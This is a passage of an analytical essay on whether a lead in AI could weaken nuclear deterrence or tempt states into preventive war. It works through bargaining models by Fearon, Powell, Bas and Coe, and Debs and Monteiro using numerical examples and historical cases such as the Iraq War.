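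Command systems are difficult targets for other reasons. Some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where they would probably survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so better tracking doesn't help. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may tell the commander to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that by most accounts could pass launch authority to local commanders if the general staff stopped responding. Historians disagree about whether it was ever fully in service.

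Missile defence is hard because the defender may have less than 30 minutes to track and hit hundreds of missiles, along with decoys that usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites American plans that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as a long-range nuclear torpedo.

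The attacker cannot rehearse any of this on the real target. Practising against every submarine at once would look like the beginning of a war, and so might testing malware on the rival's nuclear command network. Simulations can only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of systems that the rival takes great care to hide. The attacker may therefore need a very long time to become confident that the attack would work, even if it becomes able to test, build and deploy the components quickly. Lalwani imagines officials telling an American president that AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might doubt them, or might believe them and still be unwilling to risk the country on their claim.

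The political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

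The strike may not have to be perfect, however. American policy has long included "damage limitation", the idea that it is worth destroying as many enemy weapons as possible because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who thinks this way might consider 90 per cent success useful, at least for making threats more credible. Most academic theorists reply that the remaining 10 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons would still devastate the United States. The disagreement turns on how much damage a particular leader would accept, and for what, so better engineering cannot settle it.

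### The case that AI could weaken retaliation

The opposing case is that disarming strikes have so far been too expensive rather than impossible. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks that AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. Pimpale expects these savings to go to the country that leads in AI, while its rivals' costs stay the same.

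The leader could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would track mobile launchers and search for the wakes of moving submarines, while laser satellites would find stationary submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Cyber operations might delay or confuse the rival's warning systems, and missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would target any missiles the rival could still launch. Pimpale also thinks that very accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

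Pimpale's argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of an extra weapon with the cost of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in price, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. He also imagines a $100,000 interceptor, which would reverse the advantage but would require a hundredfold fall in price.

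The tenfold forecast is uncertain. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, where research and overheads make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the remaining costs, mostly of production, would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale gives a reason to expect some of this. A device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the price includes so much research and testing. He also expects larger savings in defence, where regulation and security clearances push up costs, but neither argument establishes a tenfold fall.

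Timing is a bigger problem for Pimpale's argument. A leader four months ahead could not finish a worldwide satellite network before its rival had the same AI. His plan needs a lead that either lasts through years of construction or grows during that time, as leads did in many of Sytsma's simulations. Pimpale accepts that a rival could add silos, submarines and launchers in the short term, but thinks the rival might eventually pay more for each one than the leader pays to defeat it.

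The sceptics' case is also incomplete, because it relies on the threatened state adapting in time, and states don't always do so. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. The Navy never came close to finding everything it would have needed to destroy in a disarming strike, but it had an advantage for years.

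Winter-Levy also cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. That may be right at today's pace, but Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen if AI made undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030, so that 20 years of progress took two. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, sensing would be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires. Methods of hiding might improve just as quickly, but a navy cannot replace its submarines every few years. The tenfold speed-up is an illustration, and whether AI could deliver it is one of the main unknowns for both sides.

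Cyber operations are the hardest part to judge from outside. Winter-Levy thinks nuclear command networks almost certainly contain vulnerabilities, but that states protect them better than nearly any other networks. A cyberattack that only delayed retaliation might still give the attacker time to hunt for more launchers. The attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time beforehand, and the rival might discover the intrusion and assume an attack was coming.

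Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that AI may help states hide their forces more than it helps rivals find them, by improving decoys and false signals. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" and so preserve deterrence. But his argument is untested against advanced AI, and a state that has fallen behind may produce less convincing deceptions than the leader could.

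The sceptics have a much better case if the lead is only a few months, because almost everything on Pimpale's list takes longer than that to build. The possible exception is software that suddenly gets far more out of existing sensors. A lead of several years would be harder to dismiss.

### Advantage short of domination

A leader that cannot disarm its rival may still gain a great deal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that lets a state project power widely and subdue adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. Its examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, and next-generation drones. The paper contrasts this with a "strategic monopoly", which, much like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, would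 overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy.

How long a breakthrough takes to exploit varies widely with its use. Espionage may be the quickest use, since software that finds weaknesses in a rival's networks could be useful within weeks. A state also needs less confidence to attempt espionage than to launch a nuclear strike, because a failed intrusion won't usually end in catastrophe. The effects can outlast the lead if the intruder stays hidden after the rival has developed equally good software. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

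Drones have to be manufactured, so a four-month lead in designing them might be worth little. Economic leverage builds even more slowly, taking years even in Sytsma's simulations of self-improving AI.

Even an enormous economic lead also gives a country only limited leverage over a nuclear-armed rival. By Winter-Levy's figures, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Yet these advantages have done little to make Russia or North Korea give way on the matters each cares about most. Winter-Levy argues that bargaining between nuclear powers depends less on the balance of power than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. A leader might therefore win better terms of trade, or more influence over third countries, but not the surrender of its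 rival's government.

The border between subnuclear and nuclear advantages is hard to draw. Hendrycks and his co-authors class a cyberweapon that destroys infrastructure as subnuclear because it leaves the victim's nuclear weapons intact. But a state that had just lost its electricity and water might think its survival was at stake, and it would still have those weapons. The leader could threaten such an attack to coerce a rival, but carrying it out would be extremely dangerous.

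Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that winning the race would allow complete domination over the losers. A commentary published by LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner won't rule the world, and that if AGI undermines deterrence, other countries will take large risks to keep their ability to retaliate. The first claim is right, but a state can fall well short of ruling the world and still be able to bully its neighbours.

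### When a rival believes in a lead that isn't there

A rival may take those large risks even if the leader could never carry out a disarming strike. In separate chapters of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage both warn that a state may attack because it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear forces. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe the technology can do, whether or not they are right. Even if Fearon is right that AGI will leave retaliation intact, a war could still begin because someone in power believes it won't.

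Doubt about whether a surprise attack would work also restrains the leader while doing little to reassure its rival. Suppose A and B both think A has a 30 per cent chance of destroying all of B's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. A would be reckless to try, since it would face a 70 per cent chance of retaliation. B may still find a 30 per cent chance of being disarmed intolerable, especially if it isn't sure that A sees the odds the same way.

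AI makes such disagreements more likely because nobody can count it the way they count missiles or planes. Rendall and colleagues expect states to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the belief that AGI brings a decisive advantage is itself an incentive for preventive war, particularly if the leader cannot credibly promise to hold back.

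A frightened state has options short of war, including sabotage of the leader's AI project. It can also change how it handles its nuclear weapons. Horowitz argues that the less confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways, such as automating parts of the decision to launch. He thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons could stem from its weakness in conventional forces, and that North Korea or Pakistan might be similarly tempted. If so, a leader that damages its rival's confidence without removing its weapons may face a more dangerous opponent.

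Pimpale thinks the threat could become real but expects some of the harm to come before anyone finishes building the technology. States would expand their arsenals, leave themselves less time to decide, and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that the threat will become real but worry about similar reactions. A state might let lower-ranking officers order a launch in case an attack cuts off its leaders, or drive its mobile launchers faster to make them harder to hit. Both make accidents more likely. The extra warheads and decoys would also alarm the leading state, which might then build more weapons.

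## When the leader attacks to keep its monopoly

A state that has just made a breakthrough may have a reason to start a war even though it is already ahead. Its rival still lacks the new technology but is catching up, so the leader may soon face an equal and may never again be in such a good position to fight.

War destroys things, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both do better by dividing what is at stake without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, which arises because nobody can hold a rising state to the terms it offers today.

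Suppose a leader and a follower divide a stake worth 1 every year, and both value next year's share at 90 per cent of this year's. Holding the whole stake forever is then worth 10. The leader has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today but only a 30 per cent chance from next year onwards, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 1. War now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 4. The follower can offer at most the whole stake this year. From next year it will leave the leader only 0.2 a year, just enough to prevent a war, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8, and the leader attacks. If war would also reduce the follower's payoff by 1, both would do better if the leader received 0.45 a year permanently, but the follower cannot bind itself to keep providing that share.

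Fearon's general condition for war is

δ*p*2 − *p*1 > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *p*1 and *p*2 are the follower's chances of winning now and later, *c* is what the leader loses by fighting a war, and δ is the weight on next year's share. In the example, the left side is 0.13 and the right side is 0.01.

The leader attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears being attacked. Fearon doubted that this motive often causes wars by itself. In 1914, fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders readier to risk war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia.

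The condition also makes war look too easy. A state pays the cost of war once and enjoys the winnings for ever, so a patient state hardly notices the cost. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead has war destroy a fraction *d* of the stake permanently. Patient states then fight if

*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*

where *D* is the rise in the follower's chance of winning from one round of bargaining to the next. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, *D* has to be more than 25 percentage points. A rise of 40 points in one year is enough. The same rise spread over ten years is not, because the follower can compensate the leader a little at a time. A breakthrough is therefore more dangerous than steady growth that ends in the same place.

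### A monopoly that could end at any time

In those examples, everyone knows when power will shift, but a leader with a new technology usually has to guess how long its monopoly will last. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) built this uncertainty into a model of two states, A and B, that bargain over a stake worth 1 in every round. One state proposes a division, and the other accepts it, refuses it or goes to war. If they stay at peace, chance determines whether a state that lacks the technology gets it before the next round.

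A's probability of winning a war depends on who has the technology. The numbers here are the ones used below:

| Who has the technology | Symbol | A's chance of victory |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | p00 | 0.5 |
| Only A | p10 | 0.9 |
| Only B | p01 | 0.1 |
| Both | p11 | 0.5 |

The winner of a war takes the whole stake in every later round. The destruction also lowers A's payoff by cA and B's by cB in every round. The discount factor δ is the weight on the next round relative to this one. Once A has the technology, B has a chance λ of getting it in each round.

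If only A has the technology, it attacks when

p10 − cA + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(p10 − p11) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(cA + cB)

The inequality is easier to follow with numbers. Let each side's cost be 0.1 and δ be 0.9, so that δ/(1 − δ) is 9. The condition becomes

0.8 + 3.6λ > 1 + 1.8λ

and A attacks if λ is more than about 11 per cent.

Comparing war now with war one round later gives the same threshold. If A fights now, it can expect 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, in every round, which is worth 8 in total. If it waits, B will concede up to the whole stake to avoid a war, so A gets 1 this round instead of 0.8. But B may then acquire the technology. A could then keep at most 0.6 a round, since B would fight if offered less than 0.4, and A's total would fall from 8 to 6. Because that loss of 2 comes one round later, it is worth 1.8 today. Waiting therefore gains A 0.2 but loses it 1.8 with probability λ, so the gain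 equals the expected loss when λ is about 11 per cent.

If a round lasts a year, an 11 per cent chance means the monopoly lasts nine years on average. A leader that expected it to last 20 years would wait, while one that expected five would attack. A leader therefore has a stronger motive to attack when it expects quick imitation.

The threshold rises steeply with the cost of war. If each side's cost is 0.15 instead of 0.1, A attacks only if λ exceeds 28 per cent. If the cost is 0.2 each, A never attacks, even if B is certain to get the technology in the next round, because the shift in power (0.4) is no larger than the combined cost. A smaller military advantage also raises the threshold. If the cost is 0.1 each but p10 is 0.75, λ has to exceed 78 per cent.

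Bas and Coe's simplest historical example is the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European ships began trading muskets to Māori tribes on the northern coast, who then attacked tribes further south. The wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, New Zealand lost more than a quarter of its native population to the fighting and its effects. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes knew the traders would soon reach other harbours, so they attacked while they had the advantage. The timing fits this argument, but the record would look much the same if the tribes had raided simply because muskets made raiding easier.

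The chance of imitation usually rises as the follower's work progresses. Suppose it is 2 per cent in the first year, then 5, 8 and 15 per cent. A waits for three years and attacks in the fourth, when the chance first passes the threshold. B has a 14 per cent chance of getting the technology before then and escaping the attack. Bas and Coe think this may help explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet atomic test. A follower also has a reason to hide how close it is.

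### War before anyone has the technology

The model also covers the period before either state has made the breakthrough. Let λA and λB be each state's chance of getting the technology first in a given round. The expected change in A's chance of victory is

Δp = λA(1 − λB)(p10 − p00) + (1 − λA)λB(p01 − p00) + λAλB(p11 − p00)

If the two states have equal prospects and would gain equally from the technology, the terms cancel and Δp is zero. Neither attacks, since each is as likely to gain from the next advance as to lose from it.

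Equal prospects may only postpone the war, however. Suppose λA and λB are both 10 per cent, and a state that falls behind has a 20 per cent chance of catching up. Whichever state gets the technology first will attack, because 20 per cent is above the 11 per cent threshold. The states avoid war only if both get the technology in the same round. In any given round, the chance that exactly one gets it is 18 per cent and the chance that both do is 1 per cent, so war eventually follows about 95 per cent of the time.

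Now let A's chance be 10 per cent and B's 30 per cent, leaving the probabilities of victory, the costs and δ as before. In each round there is a 7 per cent chance that only A gets the technology, a 27 per cent chance that only B does and a 3 per cent chance that both do. Δp is therefore 0.07 × 0.4 − 0.27 × 0.4, or −0.08. When the expected shift is against A, A attacks if

p00 − cA − [δ/(1 − δ)]Δp > 1 + δS

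S measures what A can still gain from peace. It is how much more than its war payoff A expects to get after the next shift, with each possible shift weighted by its probability and assuming A holds the whole stake when the shift comes. S is smaller if A expects a war later anyway.

To calculate S, suppose B has a 30 per cent chance per round of catching up if A is first, and A has a 20 per cent chance if B is first. Both are above 11 per cent, so either state would attack once it had a monopoly, and A gains nothing from peace in those cases. If both get the technology at once, there is no war and A's surplus is 2, so S is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06. The left side of the condition is 0.4 + 0.72 = 1.12 and the right side is 1 + 0.054 = 1.054, so A attacks even though neither state has the technology yet and the two are equally strong.

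The result reverses if A's chance of catching up with B is 10 per cent instead of 20. That is below the threshold, so B would no longer attack after getting the technology, and its monopoly would leave A a surplus of 2 rather than nothing. S rises to 0.6 and the right side to 1.54, so A stays at peace. A is safer as a slow imitator because B has less reason to attack it later, which gives A less reason to attack now.

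A state may attack even when it doesn't fear a future war. In one of Bas and Coe's examples, A has a 1 per cent chance per round of getting the technology and B has a 25 per cent chance. Either state would keep the peace if it got a monopoly, but A still attacks beforehand because the expected shift in power so heavily favours B.

Bas and Coe compare this situation with the Six-Day War of 1967. Israel and Egypt both had nuclear weapons programmes, and Israel's was much further along, which gave Egypt a motive for preventive attack. Israel struck first, and some historians argue that it did so partly because it thought Egyptian troop movements were preparation for an attack on its nuclear reactor at Dimona. If they are right, Israel attacked preemptively in part because it feared a preventive attack. Bas and Coe acknowledge that other historians dispute this account, which is better evidence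 of what Israel feared than of what Egypt intended.

States will fight over a future technology only if they know roughly what it will do. Most new technologies change the balance of power only modestly, so a state that knows nothing about the next one should expect a small shift and stay at peace. Israel and Egypt had seen what nuclear weapons did for other countries, but no state has yet seen what artificial general intelligence would do, which should weaken the motive to fight over it in advance. The first working system would remove much of that doubt at the same time as it gave one state a monopoly.

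### When faster imitation makes an attack pointless

In Bas and Coe's model, the prospect of quick imitation tempts the leader to attack, partly because the leader can always do so before its rival has another chance to catch up. This result is surprising, since a breakthrough that a rival can copy within weeks seems not worth fighting over. Bas and Coe note that imitation might otherwise forestall the attack, but they treat this possibility as a somewhat artificial one created by the bargaining rules.

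If a follower can catch up within months, the leader may not have time to attack first. Attacking a major power requires plans, intelligence and forces in the right places. If the leader needs six months to prepare and the follower will have the technology in four, the attack would come too late to preserve the monopoly.

The effect is more gradual when the lag is uncertain. Return to the case where only A has the technology, with a round lasting one year, and suppose an attack takes two years to prepare. A keeps the whole stake in the meantime and attacks only if B still lacks the technology. The gains below compare A's total payoff with what it would get by never attacking. (For scale, the whole stake for ever is worth 10.)

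| Chance that B catches up each year | Gain from an immediate attack | Chance that B still lacks the technology after two years | Expected gain if the attack takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.76 | 90% | −0.55 |
| 25% | 0.77 | 56% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 1.27 | 25% | 0.26 |
| 75% | 1.48 | 6% | 0.08 |

An immediate attack becomes steadily more attractive to A as imitation gets faster. An attack that takes two years to prepare is most attractive when the chance of imitation is around 30 per cent a year. At higher rates it becomes less attractive, because B has usually caught up by the time A is ready. If preparing reduces A's payoff by 0.3, A goes ahead when the chance is 25 per cent a year, but not when it is 5 or 50 per cent.

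If a follower has the same chance of catching up each day until it succeeds, and takes four months on average, it has about a 95 per cent chance of catching up within a year. The chance that it still lacks the technology after two years is roughly 1 in 400. A leader facing such a follower has a strong motive to attack but almost no opportunity to do so before the follower catches up.

Fast imitation can also reduce the leader's incentive to attack by keeping it from gaining much of a military advantage. Bas and Coe assume that the balance of power shifts as soon as a state gets the technology. But if the exploitation time is longer than the follow-on lag, A's chance of victory may hardly rise above p00 during its monopoly, leaving A with little advantage to protect.

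The most dangerous lag is therefore an intermediate one, long enough for the leader to field the technology and prepare an attack, but short enough that the leader expects to lose its advantage soon. How long that is depends on the kind of attack. A war might take years to prepare, while sabotage of a few data centres might take weeks, particularly if the breakthrough is in cyber operations. A leader that saw its breakthrough coming could also prepare the attack beforehand, and then even a four-month lag might be enough.

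### What the model leaves out

The model treats each state as a single actor that bears the full costs of its wars, but governments bear only part of them. Powell gives an example in which the ruling one of two domestic factions decides whether to fight. Suppose whichever faction rules gets 90 per cent of the country's resources and the other gets 10. The rulers have a 50 per cent chance of staying in power if there is peace and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. Even if a rival conceded the whole stake, the rulers could expect only half of it. If they have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the stake, they can expect 59 per cent of the original stake by fighting.

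So the rulers choose war, even though neither state is rising or declining and their country as a whole would do better to accept a good offer. A breakthrough makes this choice more likely by improving their odds of victory. But domestic politics can also restrain the leading state's government, if voters would punish it for an unprovoked attack or if victory would not help it stay in power.

Bas and Coe also take the speed of imitation as given, although in practice both states can influence it. The leader can guard its laboratories or restrict the sale of chips. In the first example, cutting λ from 20 per cent to 10 would make A willing to wait, so export controls might substitute for war. They might also provoke the follower, whose reaction is not included in the model.

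A follower might even slow itself down. Fearon points out that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. For this reason, a European power that gained territory sometimes allowed the others compensating gains. A follower in AI might likewise accept a limit on its computing power, but only if the leader could check that it complied. Bas and Coe justify leaving such deals out by assuming that neither side can monitor the other well enough.

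The main model has only one technology to acquire, and the danger ends once both states have it. In an appendix, Bas and Coe let new technologies keep arriving and shifting the balance of power by random amounts. In their simulations, more frequent changes make peace harder to maintain, because a state in an unusually good position has less time to benefit from it. The normally weaker state is especially tempted to fight when chance briefly improves its position. This is worrying for a field in which breakthroughs come every few months, though a state would still need time to organise an attack.

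All of this assumes that the leader's advantage will fade. In many of Sytsma's simulations of economic competition, the advantage grows instead. A leader that expects this has no reason to attack, because its position will improve if it waits. The follower then has the motive for preventive war instead.

The model also simplifies war, since the winner takes everything and the loser never recovers. A real leader might prefer a limited strike on its rival's laboratories. Bas and Coe leave out limited attacks because they think states would launch them for the same reasons as full wars. Such attacks would presumably be less destructive, but the leader might have to repeat them as the rival rebuilt. The prospect of less destruction can persuade a leader that would never start a full war to order a limited strike, though the victim may not treat it as limited.

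The assumption about losses from war does not hold against a rival with a secure nuclear arsenal. The leader in the example stops attacking once a war makes each side lose a fifth of the stake in every round. Nuclear retaliation could easily cause greater losses, and then an attack would not be worthwhile however fast the rival could imitate the breakthrough. The model applies to nuclear powers only if the leader believes that its breakthrough lets it escape retaliation or that a small attack will not escalate.

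Powell identifies another motive that requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, while a victory might end the expense for good. If both states are patient, at least one prefers to fight when a war would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two spend on arms. President Eisenhower considered something like this in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state. He thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they had a duty to start the war at the best moment. A leader that finds it ruinously expensive to stay ahead in AI might reason the same way.

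### How likely such a war is over AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025) used three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to examine whether such pressures could lead to a war over AGI. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. RAND's version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

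In Bas and Coe's model, the odds of winning may be one reason for the difference. In their example, a state that already has the technology has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, while a state without it that attacks to stop a rival's project has an even chance. The monopolist attacks once its rival's chance of catching up passes 11 per cent a round. A state with a 10 per cent chance of making the breakthrough attacks before the breakthrough only if its rival's chance is above about 28 per cent. It also has to be fairly sure that the technology will matter as much as people claim.

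In the RAND framework, as Clark quotes it in *Import AI 430*, the pressure to attack depends on four things: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. In the model, the shift corresponds to p10 − p11 and λ, and the cost of attacking corresponds to cA. Expecting a later conflict lowers S, which makes fighting now more attractive. The parameter p10 covers only part of how well an attack would work, because a strike on data centres can succeed and still delay the rival by only a few months.

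RAND finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. But a leader whose advantage will last anyway has no need to attack to preserve its monopoly. The expectation of a lasting advantage should frighten the follower more, unless the leader thinks its advantage will last only if it stops its rival now.

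Clark concludes that slow diffusion lowers the risk, but he mostly means diffusion through a country's own economy and armed forces. If AGI takes decades to change how armies fight, the follower has time to catch up and the leader has little to lose by waiting. Slow diffusion from one country to another instead reassures the leader about its monopoly and gives the follower more to fear. Clark also sees a dilemma for government advisers, since convincing political leaders that AI will be immensely powerful could make an attack more likely.

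A more pessimistic essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's theory to the period before any state has superintelligence. It argues that there is a significant risk of war, mainly because of commitment problems but also because states hide their capabilities and resolve. Fearon's theory implies a high risk if leaders expect a huge, sudden shift in power and think they can stop it without unacceptable losses, and a low risk if they doubt the shift or fear retaliation. Leaders today are probably closer to the second case, because attacking a nuclear power would clearly risk retaliation, while AGI's effect on the balance of power is still uncertain. A dramatic demonstration could quickly change leaders' estimates of that effect without making retaliation any less likely.

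RAND recommends making preventive attacks harder, for example by spreading AI development over many well-protected data centres. A leader gains little from a strike that cannot stop its rival, so this protection should weaken its motive to attack even if it also makes the rival more certain to catch up. But such sites take years to build, and a leader already considering an attack might decide to strike before they are finished.

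## How secrecy and detection change the danger

Bas and Coe's model assumes that each state is pursuing the new technology and that its rival knows this. But governments choose whether to start weapons programmes, and they sometimes start them in secret. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) builds a theory of preventive war around that choice. It argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, so a rival that can see the investment may be able to deter it.

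### A secret programme and an imperfect detector

In the simplest version, two states, a target and a deterrer, interact over two periods. In the first, the target can invest k in a weapon that will make it stronger in the second. The deterrer discovers an investment with probability ps. It never gets a false alarm, but finding nothing doesn't rule out an investment. The deterrer then either attacks, which stops the weapon, or offers the target a share of the stake.

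The formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix are easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose the stake is worth 1 in each period. The target expects 0.3 from a war without the weapon, written wT(0), and 0.7 with it, written wT(1). These are also the smallest shares it will accept in a settlement. The deterrer expects 0.5 from attacking an unarmed target, written wD(0), so a war destroys 0.2. The weapon costs 0.1, and δ, the weight on the second period, is 0.9.

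If the deterrer attacks, it gets 0.5 now and 0.7 later, worth 1.13 in total. Settling with a target that hasn't invested gives it 0.7 in both periods, worth 1.33. Settling with one that has invested is worth only 0.97, because the deterrer's later share falls to 0.3. So the deterrer prefers to attack if it is sure the target has invested, and to settle if it is sure the target hasn't.

Perfect detection therefore prevents war. The target knows that arming would bring an attack and leave it with 0.47 instead of 0.57, so it doesn't arm, and the deterrer never has to attack. A large shift in power even helps, because the deterrer has more to lose and its threat is therefore more believable.

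With poorer detection, the target may get away with it. An undetected weapon brings the target 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4) and costs 0.1. If the deterrer attacks only when it detects something, the target stays unarmed as long as

(1 − ps) × δ[wT(1) − wT(0)] ≤ k

which here means that ps has to be at least 0.72.

Suppose ps is only 0.5. Arming would benefit the target if the deterrer never attacked after a clean report. But if the target always armed, the deterrer would ignore clean reports and attack every time, and arming would be pointless. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the target arms 71 per cent of the time, and the deterrer attacks after 44 per cent of clean reports.

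In 1,000 such rivalries, 714 targets arm. The deterrer detects and attacks half of them, or 357. It detects nothing in the other 643 cases, although 357 of those targets have secret programmes. It attacks anyway in 286 of these cases, hitting 159 secret programmes and 127 states that never armed. The remaining 198 secret programmes succeed. War therefore breaks out in about 64 per cent of rivalries, and about 20 per cent of attacks hit a state that never armed.

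| Chance of detection (ps) | Target arms | Deterrer attacks after a clean report | Chance of war | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 72% | 72% | 44% |
| 25% | 63% | 63% | 69% | 34% |
| 50% | 71% | 44% | 64% | 20% |
| 70% | 81% | 7% | 60% | 2% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |

Better detection quickly reduces the share of mistaken attacks, but the chance of war hardly falls until detection passes the threshold. Below the threshold, targets even arm more often as detection improves. A report that finds no arming becomes more convincing, so the deterrer is less inclined to attack after one, and a target that arms undetected is safer. In practice, the change at the threshold would be less abrupt because governments don't know ps to the nearest percentage point. Somewhat better intelligence could still do very little to reduce the chance of war.

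### When an attack costs too much or works too well

Detection matters in this model only if the deterrer would be willing to attack. If a war destroyed 0.4 of the stake, more than the 0.36 the deterrer would lose from the shift in power, the target could arm openly. A full-scale war between nuclear powers would probably destroy too much to be worth starting, but sabotage might not.

It is harder to deter a state from seeking a lasting advantage. In a version of the model with no final period, the same weapon is worth ten times as much to the target, and detection has to reach 97 per cent before the threat of attack alone is enough to deter it from arming. At 90 per cent, the deterrer can still keep the peace by paying the target about 0.026 of the stake every period not to arm. But an attack would spare the deterrer these payments until the target could start again. With these numbers, the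 bargain fails if an attack would set the target back by about ten periods or more.

Debs and Monteiro also find that more effective attacks are more likely to hit states that are not arming. The deterrer needs less suspicion to justify an attack that works well, so targets arm less often. But the deterrer still attacks after clean reports as often as before, so more of its victims are innocent. With detection at 50 per cent, 92 per cent of attacks in this version are mistaken if an attack stops the target for one period, and 97 per cent if it stops it for five. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because the weapon in the example is cheap and its benefits permanent, which makes the deterrer attack almost whenever it can.

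Their main historical case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), Debs and Monteiro argue that Washington expected to win fairly easily, as in 1991, and thought it would be unable to remove Saddam Hussein once he had nuclear weapons. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also made the Bush administration doubt that its intelligence agencies could detect threats in time. Saddam agreed in September 2002 to admit UN inspectors for the first time in nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous, and the United States invaded. Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction. North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but attacking it would have been far more destructive because of the damage it could do with conventional weapons.

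The political scientist David Lake puts more weight on cognitive bias. He argues that Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes and didn't get the best information about what a war would cost. If he is right, better detection helps less than the model implies, because officials who have made up their minds can dismiss an accurate report. Saddam also made their mistake easier to make. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated after the invasion, concluded that he wanted to keep Iran, Israel and audiences at home unsure about his weapons. A state that has no secret programme may therefore still refuse to prove it.

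### Existence, progress and success

Bas and Coe reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that better observation can lead to an attack. They compare two extremes. If the leader can watch every step of the follower's programme, it can wait and attack just before the follower succeeds. If the leader sees nothing until the follower succeeds, it has to estimate the follower's odds of success from its own experience with the technology, and that estimate may never get high enough to justify an attack.

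In the earlier example, the leader attacks once the follower's chance of success in the coming year passes 11 per cent. If the leader knows only that the follower will finish within the next 20 years, with each year equally likely, that chance starts at 5 per cent and rises with every year that passes without success, but it doesn't exceed 11 per cent until the thirteenth year. By then, the follower has had a 60 per cent chance of finishing, whereas under perfect observation it would have had none.

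Debs and Monteiro's target hides that a programme exists, while Bas and Coe's follower hides how far a known programme has come. Debs and Monteiro's target can also decide not to arm if it expects the deterrer to find out, which prevents both the programme and the attack. Bas and Coe's follower cannot stop, so exposure only helps the leader time its attack. If the follower could stop, and knew that the leader would watch every step and attack at the end, it would have little reason to start.

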